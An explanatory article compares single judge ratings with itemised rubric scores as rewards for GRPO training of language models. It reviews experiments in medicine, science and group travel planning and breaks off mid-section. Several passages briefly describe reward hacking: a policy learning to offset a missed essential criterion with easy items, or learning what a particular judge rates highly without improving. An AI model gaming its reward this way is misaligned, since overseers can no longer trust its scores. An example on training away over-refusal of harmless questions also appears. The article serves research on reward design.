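# Itemised rubric scores or a judge's single rating as the reward in reinforcement learning

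## How a judge's verdict becomes a reward

Reinforcement learning trains a language model by giving each of its answers a numerical score, called the reward, and adjusting the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. It works best where a program can check the answer, for example by comparing a calculation with the known result or running tests on a piece of code. Most of what people ask of language models can't be checked this way, because a reply to a worried patient or a holiday plan can be good in some ways and bad in others.

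For open-ended tasks like these, developers have usually used a reward model, a network that learns from large numbers of human choices between pairs of answers. According to Wolfe's overview of the field, *Rubric-Based Rewards for RL*, this approach needs a great deal of data, gives developers less fine control over what counts as good, and can produce a reward model that favours incidental features such as length or formatting. In a newer practice, a second language model, called the judge, grades the answers of the model being trained, called the policy. Developers tell the judge in plain words what to look for, often through a rubric, which is a written list of criteria for a good answer, usually with a weight on each. Rubrics were used to test models before they were used as rewards. For example, HealthBench, a benchmark of 5,000 clinical conversations, scores replies against criteria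 that physicians wrote.

A judge can give an answer one overall number, or it can check each criterion separately and have a fixed formula combine the results into a reward, often with deductions for faults. The choice changes what the policy learns, and experiments comparing the two methods disagree about which one trains the better model.

### The training loop

In each round, the policy receives a prompt and writes several answers to it. The judge receives the prompt and an answer and writes its verdict as text. Ordinary code converts that text into a number, and an optimiser uses the numbers to adjust the policy's parameters slightly before the next round.

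NVIDIA's *LLM-as-Judge*, a tutorial for the company's NeMo Gym training toolkit, gives the example of training a policy to stop refusing harmless questions, such as how to kill a Linux process. The judge has to end with one of two labels, meaning "complied" or "refused". The code converts the judge's text into a reward by looking for whichever label comes first and returning 1.0 for "complied" or 0.0 for "refused". If it finds neither label, or if the request to the judge fails, it returns 0.5, so an answer can get half the full reward for reasons unrelated to its content.

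Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran a loop of this kind at Scale AI in *Rubrics as Rewards*, and much of the later work uses their vocabulary. Their policy, the small open model Qwen2.5-7B, wrote 16 answers to each prompt, and GPT-4o mini judged them. A stronger model with access to a reference answer had written the rubrics beforehand, averaging 7.5 criteria per question.

### From reward to advantage

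Why 16 answers and not one? Because the optimiser in these experiments, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), never uses a reward on its own. It compares each answer with the others in its group. *Part I* (2025), a study of reinforcement learning for reasoning, gives the plain form of the calculation, which comes from the 2024 paper *DeepSeekMath*. For a group of G answers with rewards r₁ to r_G, the advantage of answer i is

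$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

In GRPO, an answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the group's standard deviation. A positive advantage makes the answer more likely in future and a negative one makes it less likely, with a larger advantage in either direction causing a larger change. Older methods train a second network, the critic, to estimate the expected reward, but GRPO uses the group's mean instead.

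A judge that scores every answer two points too high does no harm, because the formula subtracts the mean. Rescaling ratings from a 1 to 10 scale to a 0 to 1 scale also leaves the advantages unchanged. Errors matter when they affect one answer but not the others in the group.

If all the answers in a group get the same reward, every numerator is zero and the policy learns nothing from the prompt. The denominator is also zero, so implementations need to avoid dividing by it; *OR Else* (2026) sets a small minimum for the standard deviation. The same paper warns that the usefulness of the estimate depends on the group size, how much the rewards differ, and even which convention the code uses for the standard deviation.

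Standard GRPO also gives all the tokens in an answer (the word fragments a model writes) the same advantage, as *Do Math Reasoning LLMs Help Predict the Impact of Public Transit Events?* (2025) explains. It therefore reinforces a bad paragraph in a good answer as much as the good ones. Itemised scoring doesn't change this, because the optimiser described here receives one number per answer however many criteria the judge checks.

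### Four rewards that are easy to confuse

Papers use "rubric reward" for different things. Two useful distinctions are whether the judge sees a rubric and who combines the criteria into a number.

In a rubric-free rating, the judge sees only the prompt and the answer. Gunjal and colleagues had the judge rate overall quality from 1 (very poor) to 10 (excellent), then rescaled the rating to between 0 and 1. The rating doesn't show what criteria the judge used. In another version, they also gave the judge a reference answer to compare with, but still no list of criteria.

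A rubric-guided rating is also a single number from 1 to 10, but the judge sees the whole rubric, with labels showing how much each criterion matters. The instructions tell it to weigh the criteria together and to mark down an answer that violates several. It gives no separate verdict on any criterion. Gunjal and colleagues call this implicit aggregation, as does the *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026). The report compares it with a weighted sum for clinical training and chooses the single rating.

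An itemised reward starts from separate verdicts. The judge decides for each criterion whether the answer meets it, and a formula that the designers fixed beforehand does the rest. Gunjal and colleagues call their version explicit aggregation:

$$r = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

Here c_j is 1 if the answer meets criterion j and 0 if it does not, and w_j is the criterion's weight. The weights were set by hand: 1.0 for criteria labelled Essential, 0.7 for Important, 0.3 for Optional and 0.9 for Pitfall, which covers common mistakes. Some pipelines instead score a few broad dimensions, such as accuracy or safety, on a short scale, and the same formula can use those scores.

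In a hybrid method, the judge scores the items and also chooses their weights separately for each answer. This produces item scores, as an itemised reward does, but two answers with identical scores can get different rewards, and the designers no longer control the trade-offs. Gunjal and colleagues, by contrast, suggest future work on changing the weights during training, say from correctness early on to style later. Such a schedule would still apply the same weights to every answer in a group.

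The formula can account for faults in two ways. Gunjal and colleagues phrase a pitfall positively ("The response avoids misinformation"), so that an answer earns credit for avoiding it. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) instead gives a criterion for bad behaviour a negative weight, so that the formula subtracts a penalty. With yes-or-no criteria, the two differ only by a constant and a change of scale, and GRPO removes both. The exception is an answer whose penalties exceed its credits. The second formula sets that answer's reward to zero, and more faults do not lower it further.

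The formula can also combine scores in ways other than adding them. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) separates the weights, which scale each criterion's contribution, from the aggregation rule, which determines how the scores combine. The rule can give credit for a group of criteria only if the answer meets all of them, or it can include a veto, so that failing one criterion cancels credit earned on others.

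### One call or many

To compute an itemised reward for each answer, the pipeline can either send the judge the whole rubric in one request and get back a verdict on every criterion, or send each criterion in a separate request. With 16 answers per prompt and an average of 7.5 criteria, the first method takes 16 requests per prompt and the second takes about 120.

Judging each criterion in a separate request raises the cost much less than the number of requests. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared one request per criterion with one request per text, using three inexpensive commercial judges on 1,021 texts that needed 5,003 verdicts in total. Separate calls meant 4.9 times as many requests but cost only 1.8 times as much for two of the judges and 1.2 times as much for the third. The judge has to reason and write an explanation for every criterion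 either way, and that output makes up most of the cost. Providers also charge less for the opening instructions when every request repeats them.

The evidence is mixed on whether spending the extra money improves accuracy. Pan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *RubricEval*, found a large benefit. When the judges explained themselves before answering, separate calls raised accuracy from 69.9% to 77.4% for Qwen2.5-32B and from 70.4% to 82.2% for GPT-4.1 (these figures give met and unmet criteria equal weight). Rao and Callison-Burch found little benefit. In 16 of their 27 comparisons, the two methods were equivalent to within five points, and seven comparisons were inconclusive. Of the four clear differences, two favoured each method.

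The later study's newer judges may explain part of the difference, but the way Pan and colleagues built their test probably matters too. They had four judges read each full checklist in one pass and kept only the criteria on which the judges disagreed. Reading the whole list at once was least dependable for these criteria, so the 7 to 12 points are likely to be an upper estimate for ordinary ones.

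Some pipelines send the judge a few criteria at a time. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) sends at most four per request. Current toolkits let users make these choices in a settings file. Harbor's *Judge Criteria* documents a toolkit for scoring the work of AI agents, which can judge all criteria in one call or use an "individual" mode with a call for each. A separate setting selects the formula for combining the scores, which can be a weighted mean, a plain weighted sum that allows negative weights, a rule that every criterion must pass, or a rule that only the non-optional ones must. If a call times out, the toolkit logs an error and scores the affected criteria as zero, so only the log distinguishes a timeout from a missed criterion.

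### Four answers to one question

To see how these choices affect the training signal, suppose a user writes that a crushing chest pain started twenty minutes ago. The rubric has four criteria. The answer should refer the user to emergency care (weight 1.0), explain that such pain can mean a heart attack (0.7), suggest noting when the pain began (0.3), and suggest having a list of medicines ready (0.3). The policy writes four answers.

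| Answer | Criteria met | Overall rating | Advantage | Itemised reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | referral, reason | 8 | +0.58 | 0.74 | +1.10 |
| B | referral, both tips | 8 | +0.58 | 0.70 | +0.73 |
| C | reason, both tips | 7 | −1.73 | 0.57 | −0.37 |
| D | referral only | 8 | +0.58 | 0.43 | −1.46 |

The weights add up to 2.3, so answer A scores (1.0 + 0.7) / 2.3, or 0.74. The same calculation gives the other answers' scores.

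Under the overall rating, the policy learns to send the user to emergency care, which matters most. C never does this, and it is the only response that gets a 7 and the only one that training makes less likely. The policy learns nothing else, because the bare instruction in D is reinforced exactly as much as the fuller answer in A.

The itemised reward gives all four answers different scores. It also ranks C above D, which is wrong because a user with a possible heart attack is better off with one line that says to call an ambulance than with a tidy explanation that doesn't. C makes up for the missing referral with three easier items, which together weigh 1.3 against the referral's 1.0. This is compensation, and a policy can learn to do it if it raises the reward. The weights in *Rubrics as Rewards* also allow it. The instructions for writing those rubrics say that an answer without an Essential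 item is invalid, yet two Important items at 0.7 each outweigh one Essential item at 1.0.

The rating has looked like the safer signal so far, but GRPO can penalise a judge's mistake as heavily as a real fault. Suppose all four answers deserved an 8 and the judge mistakenly gave C a 7. The ratings would be 8, 8, 7 and 8, and C would get −1.73, just as it did for the missing referral. Ratings of 8, 8, 2 and 8 also give C −1.73, so a small fault is penalised as heavily as a severe one. (With the other common convention for the standard deviation, the figure is −1.50 in all three cases.) A lone low score weighs more in larger groups. One 7 among fifteen 8s has an advantage of −3.87, while each 8 gets +0.26. One-point mistakes are not rare. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) reports that single ratings shift with the random seed and cluster near the top of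 the scale.

The judge also makes mistakes on individual items, and the harm from each mistake depends on the item's weight. If the judge misses the referral in A, the best answer, A's advantage falls to −1.34, the lowest in the group. If it misses one tip in B, B's advantage falls from +0.73 to −0.10.

### The case for itemising

Designers give several reasons for preferring separate scores and a fixed formula. These reasons are claims about what happens in training and need to be tested.

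One advantage of the fixed sum is control. The people who build the pipeline set the weights, so they decide how much a missing referral lowers the score. In the example, raising the referral's weight from 1.0 to 1.4 is enough to move D above C. Gunjal and colleagues acknowledge this advantage but add that the fixed sum can be brittle and that good weights are hard to find. For instance, if the rubric included two more tips at 0.3 each, an answer that offered all four tips and the reason would beat D again.

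Itemising also makes a reward easier to audit. *AsymmetryZero* (2026), a framework for turning experts' preferences into tests, records which criteria passed or failed, how much weight each contributed and where judges disagreed. With a record like this, a reader can trace C's 0.57 to the missing referral, whereas a single rating of 7 has no breakdown to check. The reader can also check the arithmetic and see each verdict, though the verdicts may still be wrong. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* describes rewards built from criteria as less prone to over-optimisation, where the policy raises its score without getting better. However, it compares them with reward models that learn from human preferences, not with a rating from a judge that has read the rubric, which is a much closer rival.

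*AsymmetryZero* also claims that itemised scoring gives a denser signal than a single verdict, and the four separate advantages in the table seem to support this. The four weights in the example can produce ten different totals, no more than a scale from 1 to 10 allows. The itemised reward is still finer because judges tend to use only a few points of their scale, so the gain depends on the judge's habits and on whether the answers in a group differ on the criteria.

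Weaker judges may be good enough to apply a rubric, but this depends heavily on the model. The argument for them is that checking whether an answer mentions an ambulance is easier than assessing the whole answer. Gunjal and colleagues report that rubrics help small judges most, but they compared ratings made with a rubric to ratings made without one. Their evidence supports showing the judge the rubric, but they didn't test adding up separate verdicts. Pan and colleagues tested separate verdicts directly. On the easier part of their benchmark, two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, reached about 64% and 65%, where guessing would give 50%. Qwen3-8B, a newer model of similar size, reached 82%.

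Finally, research on human examiners has found a halo effect, in which their general impression of a piece of work influences their marks for each part of it. Asking a judge a narrow question about each criterion should make a pleasant tone count for less. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, looked for the effect in twelve models that marked school essays. Sub-scores from a single call reflected a common impression, and using a separate call for each dimension halved the effect. This is an exploratory result from one author's preprint, and the study marked essays rather than producing training rewards. Still, it suggests that the benefit comes from the separate calls, so a pipeline that requests all the itemised scores at once may keep much of the halo effect.

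## Scale AI's medical and science experiments: three rewards compared

OpenAI trained models on itemised checks before Scale AI did. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, wanted a model that would refuse dangerous requests briefly and without a lecture, but still help with harmless requests that merely sound dangerous. They broke this policy into yes-or-no statements about an answer, for instance that it contains a short apology or that it criticises the user's morals. A judge considered each statement separately, and the pipeline recorded the probability of a "yes". These probabilities, and a few more calculated from them, gave 18 to 23 numbers per answer. The reward was a weighted sum of these numbers plus the score from an ordinary reward model trained on human judgements of helpfulness.

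The designers didn't choose the weights by hand. For each prompt, a language model wrote four answers whose correct order the designers already knew. If the model ought to refuse, for example, the four were a perfect refusal, two clumsy ones and an answer that gave the user the forbidden content. A fitting step then looked for weights that put each better answer *a* ahead of each worse answer *b* by at least one point of total reward R. It did so by minimising the average, over all such pairs, of

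$$\max\bigl(0,\; 1 + R(b) - R(a)\bigr)$$

With so few weights to find, this takes a couple of minutes on a laptop.

Human reviewers found that 97.3% of the trained model's answers were free of forbidden content and that it complied with 97.0% of harmless requests. A model trained on human safety ratings produced no forbidden content but complied with only 84.7% of harmless requests. A third model, trained only to be helpful, avoided forbidden content in 93.6% of its answers and complied with 98.1% of harmless requests, so the first model's safety improvement over it was modest.

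Mu and colleagues chose narrow checks because, in their experience, language models answer a specific question more accurately than they rate an answer against a long policy. They didn't test whether this difference mattered by training a model on such a rating. Narrow checks still needed a strong judge. Their largest judge got 93.6% of the verdicts right, the next size down got 74.8%, and the smallest got 43.8%.

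### A rubric for every question

OpenAI used the same rules for every request of a given type, but Gunjal and colleagues used a separate rubric for each of about 40,000 questions, half medical and half scientific. Experts would have been too expensive at that scale, so GPT-4o wrote the medical rubrics and o3-mini the scientific ones. The model received each question with a reference answer, and turned the facts and reasoning in that answer into a list of things to check. For a question about kidney stones, an Essential item might be that the answer names a non-contrast helical CT scan as the most sensitive test. The instructions required each item to make sense by itself, so that a judge with no medical training could apply it.

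In the medical set, 31% of the items were Essential, 34% Important, 22% Optional and 13% Pitfall. The writing model also proposed a weight for each item, but the itemised sum used the hand-set weight for each label instead. Under the hand-set weights, a Pitfall counted almost as much as an Essential item (0.9 against 1.0), whereas the writing model could give an Essential item 5 points but take away no more than 2 for a Pitfall.

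The itemised sum works correctly only if pitfalls describe good behaviour, yet the instructions that Gunjal and colleagues published tell the writing model to begin a pitfall with "Does not mention" or "Recommends" and to give it a negative weight. Items worded that way describe faults, so if they reached the judge unchanged, the itemised sum would have given an answer 0.9 for leaving out something important. A judge giving one overall rating could have used the label "Pitfall" to interpret the item correctly, but a fixed formula couldn't. Perhaps someone reworded the items before training. If not, the error would have disadvantaged the itemised sum in particular.

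### Five rewards for the same policy

Every run used the same training loop, with Qwen2.5-7B as the policy and GPT-4o mini as the main judge, and only the reward changed. Two rewards were ratings without a rubric, and for one of them the judge could compare the response with a reference answer. A third was an itemised sum over a generic rubric that was the same for every question. The last two used each question's own rubric, one as an itemised sum and the other as a rubric-guided rating.

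Gunjal and colleagues tested the medical policies on HealthBench and the science policies on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice test of difficult science questions. The rubric-guided rating gave the best results overall. It beat the rubric-free rating by up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, and it beat the rating with a reference answer by a small but consistent margin.

These percentages are relative, so a 31% gain would turn a score of 20 into about 26. They also changed between versions. Scale AI's web summary of the July 2025 paper by Gunjal and colleagues gives a gain of 28%, from 24.9% to 31.9%, on HealthBench-1k, a subset of 1,000 HealthBench prompts. The October revision gives 31% for HealthBench as a whole, and the 2026 ICLR conference version keeps both 31% and 7%.

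The best result in the study came from a judge that read the rubric's criteria and then gave a single rating. The itemised sum, which used the same rubrics, came second, though it still produced better policies than both the untrained Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen's own instruction-tuned version. Most of the benefit therefore came from having a rubric, and summing its item scores brought no further gain. Gunjal and colleagues regard the fixed sum as easier to interpret and leave the choice to the people building each system.

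The generic rubric did badly, even though it also summed itemised scores. Its four equally weighted items were whether the answer was correct, complete, concise and useful. Gunjal and colleagues blame its generality, because it misses what a particular question needs and the mistakes people usually make on it. Coarse scoring may also have hurt. Four yes-or-no items with equal weights can produce only five different totals, so many of the 16 answers to a prompt must have received the same reward, and GRPO can't learn to prefer one tied answer over another.

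GPT-4o mini judged the answers in both training and the HealthBench test. This weakens all the HealthBench results, because a policy that had learned what this judge rates highly would have scored well both times. GPQA-Diamond is less exposed to this problem because its questions have known answers. The smaller gain there is evidence that the policy improved, though a multiple-choice test covers little of what a rubric is meant to capture.

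### How much came from the reference answer

A rubric written from a reference answer gives the judge both a list of things to check and information about what a correct answer contains. A smaller set of experiments on HealthBench-1k helps to separate their effects. Gunjal and colleagues trained policies on about 3,500 other HealthBench prompts, for which physicians had already written rubrics, and compared several kinds of supervision.

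| Training signal | Score on HealthBench-1k |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers, no reward | 20.4% |
| Rubric-free rating | 23.9% |
| Rating against a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric-guided, rubric written by a model without the reference | 32.0% |
| Rubric-guided, rubric written by physicians | 34.8% |
| Rubric-guided, rubric written by a model with the reference | 35.9% |

Replacing the rubric-free rating with the best rubric-guided one raises the score by 12 points, or about 50%. Showing the judge a reference answer without a rubric raises it by 7.8 points, and using a rubric written without the reference raises it by 8.1. These gains overlap substantially, since the two together add 12 points rather than 16. In this experiment, a team that already had good reference answers would have gained about four more points by turning them into rubrics.

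In the table, Gunjal and colleagues' weakest rubric method differs from the rating against a reference answer by 0.3 points, which is too small to distinguish from chance on a thousand prompts. They nevertheless write that even this method "significantly surpasses" the rating.

The results support Scale AI's claim that a model can write rubrics about as useful as a physician's. Scale AI also tried six models as rubric writers, all without reference answers. The resulting policies scored between 31.1% and 34.2%, with GPT-4o's rubrics giving the highest score. Rubrics from Qwen-7B, a much smaller model, gave 31.9%, eight points above the score with no rubric. So a fairly ordinary rubric helped the judge, and writing it with a reference answer made it better.

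All the rubric scores in the table come from single ratings. None of these experiments used a sum of separate verdicts as the reward, so the 35.9% isn't evidence for that method.

### Taking parts of the rubric away

Gunjal and colleagues found that removing the penalties or the weights from their rubric did not lower the policy's score. The policy scored 37.2% with the complete rubric, 37.2% without the pitfall criteria, and 38.8% without the labels that mark some criteria as more important than others.

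Penalties may still be useful in general, despite the unchanged score. A model that writes a rubric in advance has to predict which mistakes the policy will make. If no answer contains a penalised mistake, all 16 answers get the same credit for avoiding it, which GRPO then subtracts out. The wording problem described above could also have weakened the pitfall criteria. Pipelines that subtract points for errors, such as one for virtual try-on images, offer other evidence on penalties.

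The score was 1.6 points higher without the labels, but a difference that small on a thousand prompts could easily be noise, so these labels probably didn't matter much. This weakens the argument that itemised rewards give designers useful control through the weights, because here the designers' priorities made no measurable difference to the total score. Those priorities could still matter where getting one item wrong is dangerous, since the average score over a thousand medical questions would barely change if a policy failed to recommend calling an ambulance in three of them.

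### Smaller judges

Gunjal and colleagues also claim that rubrics make training depend less on the size of the judge. They trained policies with each of four judges, once with the rubric and once without.

| Judge during training | Rubric-guided rating | Rubric-free rating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 27.9% | 25.3% |
| Qwen-32B | 26.2% | 25.4% |
| Qwen-14B | 25.0% | 24.9% |
| Qwen-7B | 26.7% | 22.0% |

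The scores span 2.9 points with a rubric and 3.4 without one. This slight narrowing comes from one judge, Qwen-7B, which gained 4.7 points from the rubric, while Qwen-14B gained 0.1. Scores also did not rise consistently with judge size, since the smallest judge trained a better policy than either of the two larger Qwen models. Because the differences are so small and irregular, the table supports using a rubric with a very small judge but provides little evidence about the sizes in between. With GPT-4o mini as the judge, the rubric's advantage was about 10%, well below the headline 31%.

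A separate test of the judges gave a clearer result. Gunjal and colleagues took 3,027 answers that clinicians had approved and had the model o3 write a worse version of each, for example by removing a safety warning or making the advice vaguer. Judges of different sizes then rated both versions from 1 to 10. At every size, judges with the rubric gave the original the higher score more often than judges without it, and the small judges improved most. Rubrics written from reference answers worked better than rubrics written without them. But if the reference was the clinician-approved answer itself, part of that advantage came from the test's design, because an answer will score higher than a worse version of itself on a checklist drawn from it.

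Both tests used single ratings, so they don't show that small judges also gain from scoring each item separately, which costs more.

### ARES: the same question with broader data

A newer study appears to favour itemised scoring. In *ARES*, Li, Bao and colleagues (2026) built a training set of about 102,000 questions from web documents. For each document, a model wrote a question, a reference answer and a weighted rubric together. The rubrics averaged about 11 criteria, and roughly a quarter of the criteria described faults and carried negative weights. The questions covered ten fields, from social science to travel, and about 14% were medical. The policy was Qwen3-4B-Base, a small model with no earlier instruction training, and the larger Qwen3-32B judged eight answers per question.

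Li and colleagues trained this policy with four rewards on the same questions, then tested it on seven benchmarks. The question-specific itemised reward had the best average, 52.69, followed by a general rubric at 51.79 and a rubric-free judge at 49.53. They conclude that structured rubrics beat overall judgements on average.

Almost all of that lead comes from one benchmark, IFEval, which tests whether a model follows explicit instructions about things such as format, length and keywords. The last column below shows the averages for the other six benchmarks.

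| Reward | Average of seven | HealthBench | IFEval | Average without IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rubric-free rating | 49.53 | 44.43 | 34.20 | 52.08 |
| Comparison with reference answer | 46.25 | 50.13 | 10.54 | 52.20 |
| General rubric | 51.79 | 45.97 | 45.66 | 52.81 |
| Question-specific rubric | 52.69 | 41.45 | 54.88 | 52.32 |

Without IFEval, all four rewards score within 0.8 points of one another and the general rubric comes first. The gain on IFEval is still large and useful, at 20.7 points over the rubric-free judge and 9.2 over the general rubric. It also makes sense, because a requirement to write under 200 words or include a certain term is easy to put in a checklist and easy for a judge forming a general impression to overlook. Li and colleagues explain that the reward based on a reference answer failed here because an answer can closely resemble the reference and still break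 the instructions.

Even with IFEval included, the difference between the two rubrics is uncertain. The 95% intervals for their averages run from 51.3 to 54.0 for the question-specific rubric and from 50.4 to 53.2 for the general one. The rubric-free judge's interval ends at 50.9, so it doesn't overlap with the question-specific rubric's. These intervals account for chance in the test scores but not for variation between training runs.

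On HealthBench, the results contradict Scale AI's. The question-specific rubric scored lowest of the four rewards, three points below a judge with no rubric, and chance in the test scores is unlikely to explain the gap. Li and colleagues present healthcare as one of the areas where their method gains most. It does outperform continued pretraining, imitation of reference answers and simple right-or-wrong rewards there, but it does worse than every other reward that used a judge.

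Several differences between the studies could account for this. Scale AI's medical policy trained only on medical questions, while most ARES questions were not medical. Each ARES rubric also comes from a single web document, so it rewards an answer for covering that document's contents, which may not be what a physician would want a patient to hear. The ARES reward was an itemised sum, whereas the best Scale AI results came from a rubric-guided rating. Neither group tested which of these differences matters.

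The ARES comparison has a more basic limitation as a guide to choosing between a single rating and a sum of rubric scores. Its rubric-free judge gave one number without seeing any criteria, while its rubric judge saw the criteria and scored them one by one. If the rubric judge does better, the reason could be the criteria or the separate scoring. The experiment did not test a judge that saw the rubric and gave a single rating, which was the method that performed best at Scale AI.

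Gunjal and colleagues compared the judge's single rating with the weighted sum, but the two rewards differed in several ways. For the sum, the judge gave yes-or-no verdicts instead of a score from 1 to 10, and hand-set weights replaced its own weighing of the criteria. The sum may have performed worse because the verdicts were poor, because the weights were poor, or because simple addition lets easy items make up for a missed essential one. Depending on the cause, the remedy would be a better judge, better weights or a different rule for combining the scores. Identifying the cause requires a test that keeps the verdicts the same and varies only how the formula uses them. A later experiment on clinical advice comes closer to this by holding the criteria fixed.

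## Travel plans for groups: why the same answer gets different ratings

*Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes one experiment, run at Alibaba on travel plans for groups, that keeps a judge's scores fixed and changes only how a formula combines them. The experiment measures noise in the reward, not the quality of a trained policy. One itinerary has to serve several people who want different things, so a judge has to estimate how well the plan suits each traveller and decide whose wishes count for more. Zheng and colleagues argue that the second step varies between readings of the same plan.

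### Sixty plans, reworded

The researchers took five real travel requests and expanded each to groups of two, three, five and eight people. For every request and group size they made a good, a middling and a poor plan, 60 plans in all. They then reworded each plan in 55 ways. Some rewordings only changed the order of the sections about each traveller, or turned prose into bullet points. For others, a language model paraphrased the text or explained a trade-off by giving the effect before the cause. To keep the content constant, they based the rewordings on a structured record of the plan's places, times and prices, and of which requirements it met.

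Three judges (Qwen3.5-Plus, Gemini-3-Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Flash) rated every version from 1 to 10, and rated the unchanged text five more times. The sampling temperature was zero, which makes a model pick the most likely next word every time. Gemini always gave the same text the same rating, so any change in its ratings came from the change in wording.

One weekend trip to Fuzhou had to suit a photographer who preferred quiet places, a person with limited mobility, and a person on a tight schedule who wanted popular sights. Changing only the order in which the plan discussed the three travellers changed Gemini's rating by up to two points, from 3.5 to 5.5. DeepSeek's ratings of five orders ranged from 3.5 to 8.3.

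Averaged over the judges, the variance caused by rewording rose from 0.59 with two travellers to 1.10 with eight for the good and middling plans. For poor plans it fell from 0.86 to 0.25, probably because ratings near the bottom of the scale can't vary much. Individual judges differed greatly. Gemini's variance on middling plans grew more than sixfold, while Qwen's shrank by about a fifth.

Zheng and colleagues' breakdown only partly supports their conclusion that the instability comes from how a text presents the people and not from wording in general. With eight travellers, reordering the sections about each person produced a variance of 0.85, against 0.52 for minor formatting changes, but an ordinary paraphrase produced 0.84. Three of the four largest variances also came from rewordings that a language model wrote, which may have slightly changed the substance.

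### Five ways to score the same plans

Zheng and colleagues then compared a direct rating with more structured methods, using only Gemini and only the good and middling plans. The direct rating was close to a rubric-guided one, because the judge worked through five named aspects, such as the budget and other firm requirements, the timetable, and fairness, before giving one number.

| Scoring method | 2 people | 3 people | 5 people | 8 people | Growth from 2 to 8 |
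|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One direct rating | 0.45 | 0.72 | 1.61 | 1.57 | 3.50 times |
| Five dimensions, fixed weights | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.79 | 0.82 | 1.18 times |
| Yes-or-no checklist, fixed weights | 1.10 | 1.06 | 1.47 | 2.22 | 2.01 times |
| One score per person, judge picks weights | 0.61 | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.96 | 1.58 times |
| One score per person, equal weights | 0.60 | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.72 | 1.20 times |

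The numbers are variances, so a lower number means more consistent ratings. With eight travellers, the direct rating's variance was almost twice that of the weighted sum of five dimensions. With two travellers, the direct rating had the lowest variance of all the methods. These figures therefore support using a fixed formula to reduce noise for the larger groups, but not for the smallest.

The checklist was noisier than the direct rating for every group size except five, even though it is itemised and uses a fixed formula. A yes-or-no item has no middle score, so a doubt that might move a ten-point score by one point can flip it. The checklist's variance also doubled between the two-person version and the eight-person version, which had 18 more questions because there were three for each traveller. A longer list should give a steadier total, since independent mistakes tend to cancel out,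 so either the judge applied long lists less reliably or its mistakes came in clusters.

The last two rows are a controlled test of the weights, since both use the same scores for each person but the final row replaces the judge's weights with equal ones. With eight travellers, equal weights lowered the variance from 0.96 to 0.72. Scoring each person separately, with the judge still picking the weights, had already lowered it to 0.96 from the direct rating's 1.57. About 70% of the total reduction therefore came from separate scoring and the rest from equal weights.

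### Where the variance comes from

Zheng and colleagues explain these results with a model of what goes into a single rating. Let u_i be traveller i's true satisfaction with the plan and w_i the weight that traveller ought to have, with all the weights adding up to 1. The correct reward R is the sum of each weight times each satisfaction. The judge's estimate of a satisfaction is off by an error δ_i, its weight is off by η_i, and a leftover error ε affects the final number:

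$$\hat{R} = \sum_i (w_i + \eta_i)(u_i + \delta_i) + \varepsilon$$

Multiplying out the brackets gives

$$\hat{R} = R + \sum_i w_i\delta_i + \sum_i \eta_i u_i + \sum_i \eta_i\delta_i + \varepsilon$$

For a given plan, R doesn't change. If the errors average zero, if the δ, η and ε errors are independent of one another, and if the δ errors for different travellers are also independent, the variances of the parts simply add:

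$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat{R}) = \sum_i w_i^2\sigma_{\delta_i}^2 + \operatorname{Var}\Bigl(\sum_i \eta_i u_i\Bigr) + \sum_i \sigma_{\eta_i}^2\sigma_{\delta_i}^2 + \sigma_\varepsilon^2$$

The term with the squared weights is estimation noise, which comes from misjudging how satisfied people are. The next term is weight drift, which comes from changing how much each person's satisfaction counts. The product of the two errors is usually small, and σ_ε² is the leftover noise.

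Weight drift changes the rating only when the travellers differ in satisfaction. The weights add up to 1, so raising one means lowering another. With two travellers whose satisfaction scores are u₁ and u₂, moving an amount η of weight from the second to the first changes the rating by η(u₁ − u₂). If a tenth of the weight moves, the rating stays at 6 when both travellers are at 6, but changes by 0.6 when one is at 9 and the other at 3.

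For larger groups, Zheng and colleagues assume that every weight drifts with the same variance σ_η² and that every pair of weights has the same covariance c. The drifts always add up to zero, so the variance of their sum is zero too:

$$0 = n\sigma_\eta^2 + n(n-1)c, \qquad\text{so}\qquad c = -\frac{\sigma_\eta^2}{n-1}$$

Putting this covariance into the weight-drift term gives

$$\operatorname{Var}\Bigl(\sum_i \eta_i u_i\Bigr) = \frac{n^2}{n-1}\,\sigma_\eta^2\,\operatorname{Var}_i(u_i)$$

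Var_i(u_i) measures how much satisfaction differs between the travellers. The term is zero if the weights don't vary or if everyone is equally satisfied.

Larger groups get noisier ratings, but the formula's weight term is about a third smaller for eight travellers than for two. Although the factor n²/(n − 1) rises from 4 to 9.1, the smaller drift in each person's weight more than offsets the increase. Zheng and colleagues measured a typical drift of 5% of a weight with two travellers and 10.6% with eight, which comes to 0.025 and 0.013 for average weights of 1/2 and 1/8. If drift still did more damage in larger groups, either satisfaction differed more within them or the weights drifted less evenly than the formula assumes.

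In one example, five travellers' satisfaction scores for a plan were 8, 8, 6, 2 and 1. In one rewording, the judge gave more weight than usual to the two unhappy travellers and less to the other three, which lowered the plan's score by 0.69 points.

On average, drift was a minor source of noise. It explained between 2% and 7% of the variance in scores where the judge wrote down its weights. With eight travellers, it typically moved a score by 14% of a standard deviation, and by 38% in the worst 5% of cases. That standard deviation is the spread among rewordings of a single plan, which is itself noise, so the 14% and 38% don't show how drift compares with real differences between answers. Zheng and colleagues nevertheless treat them as the share of GRPO's signal that drift can corrupt. A direct rating comes without written weights, so there is no record of how much of its 3.5-fold growth was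 drift.

### How often noise reverses the update

GRPO compares each reward with the group's mean, so noise does the most harm when it moves an answer's reward to the other side of that mean and training pushes the policy in the wrong direction. Zheng and colleagues calculate how often this happens if each rating contains an independent, normally distributed error with variance σ².

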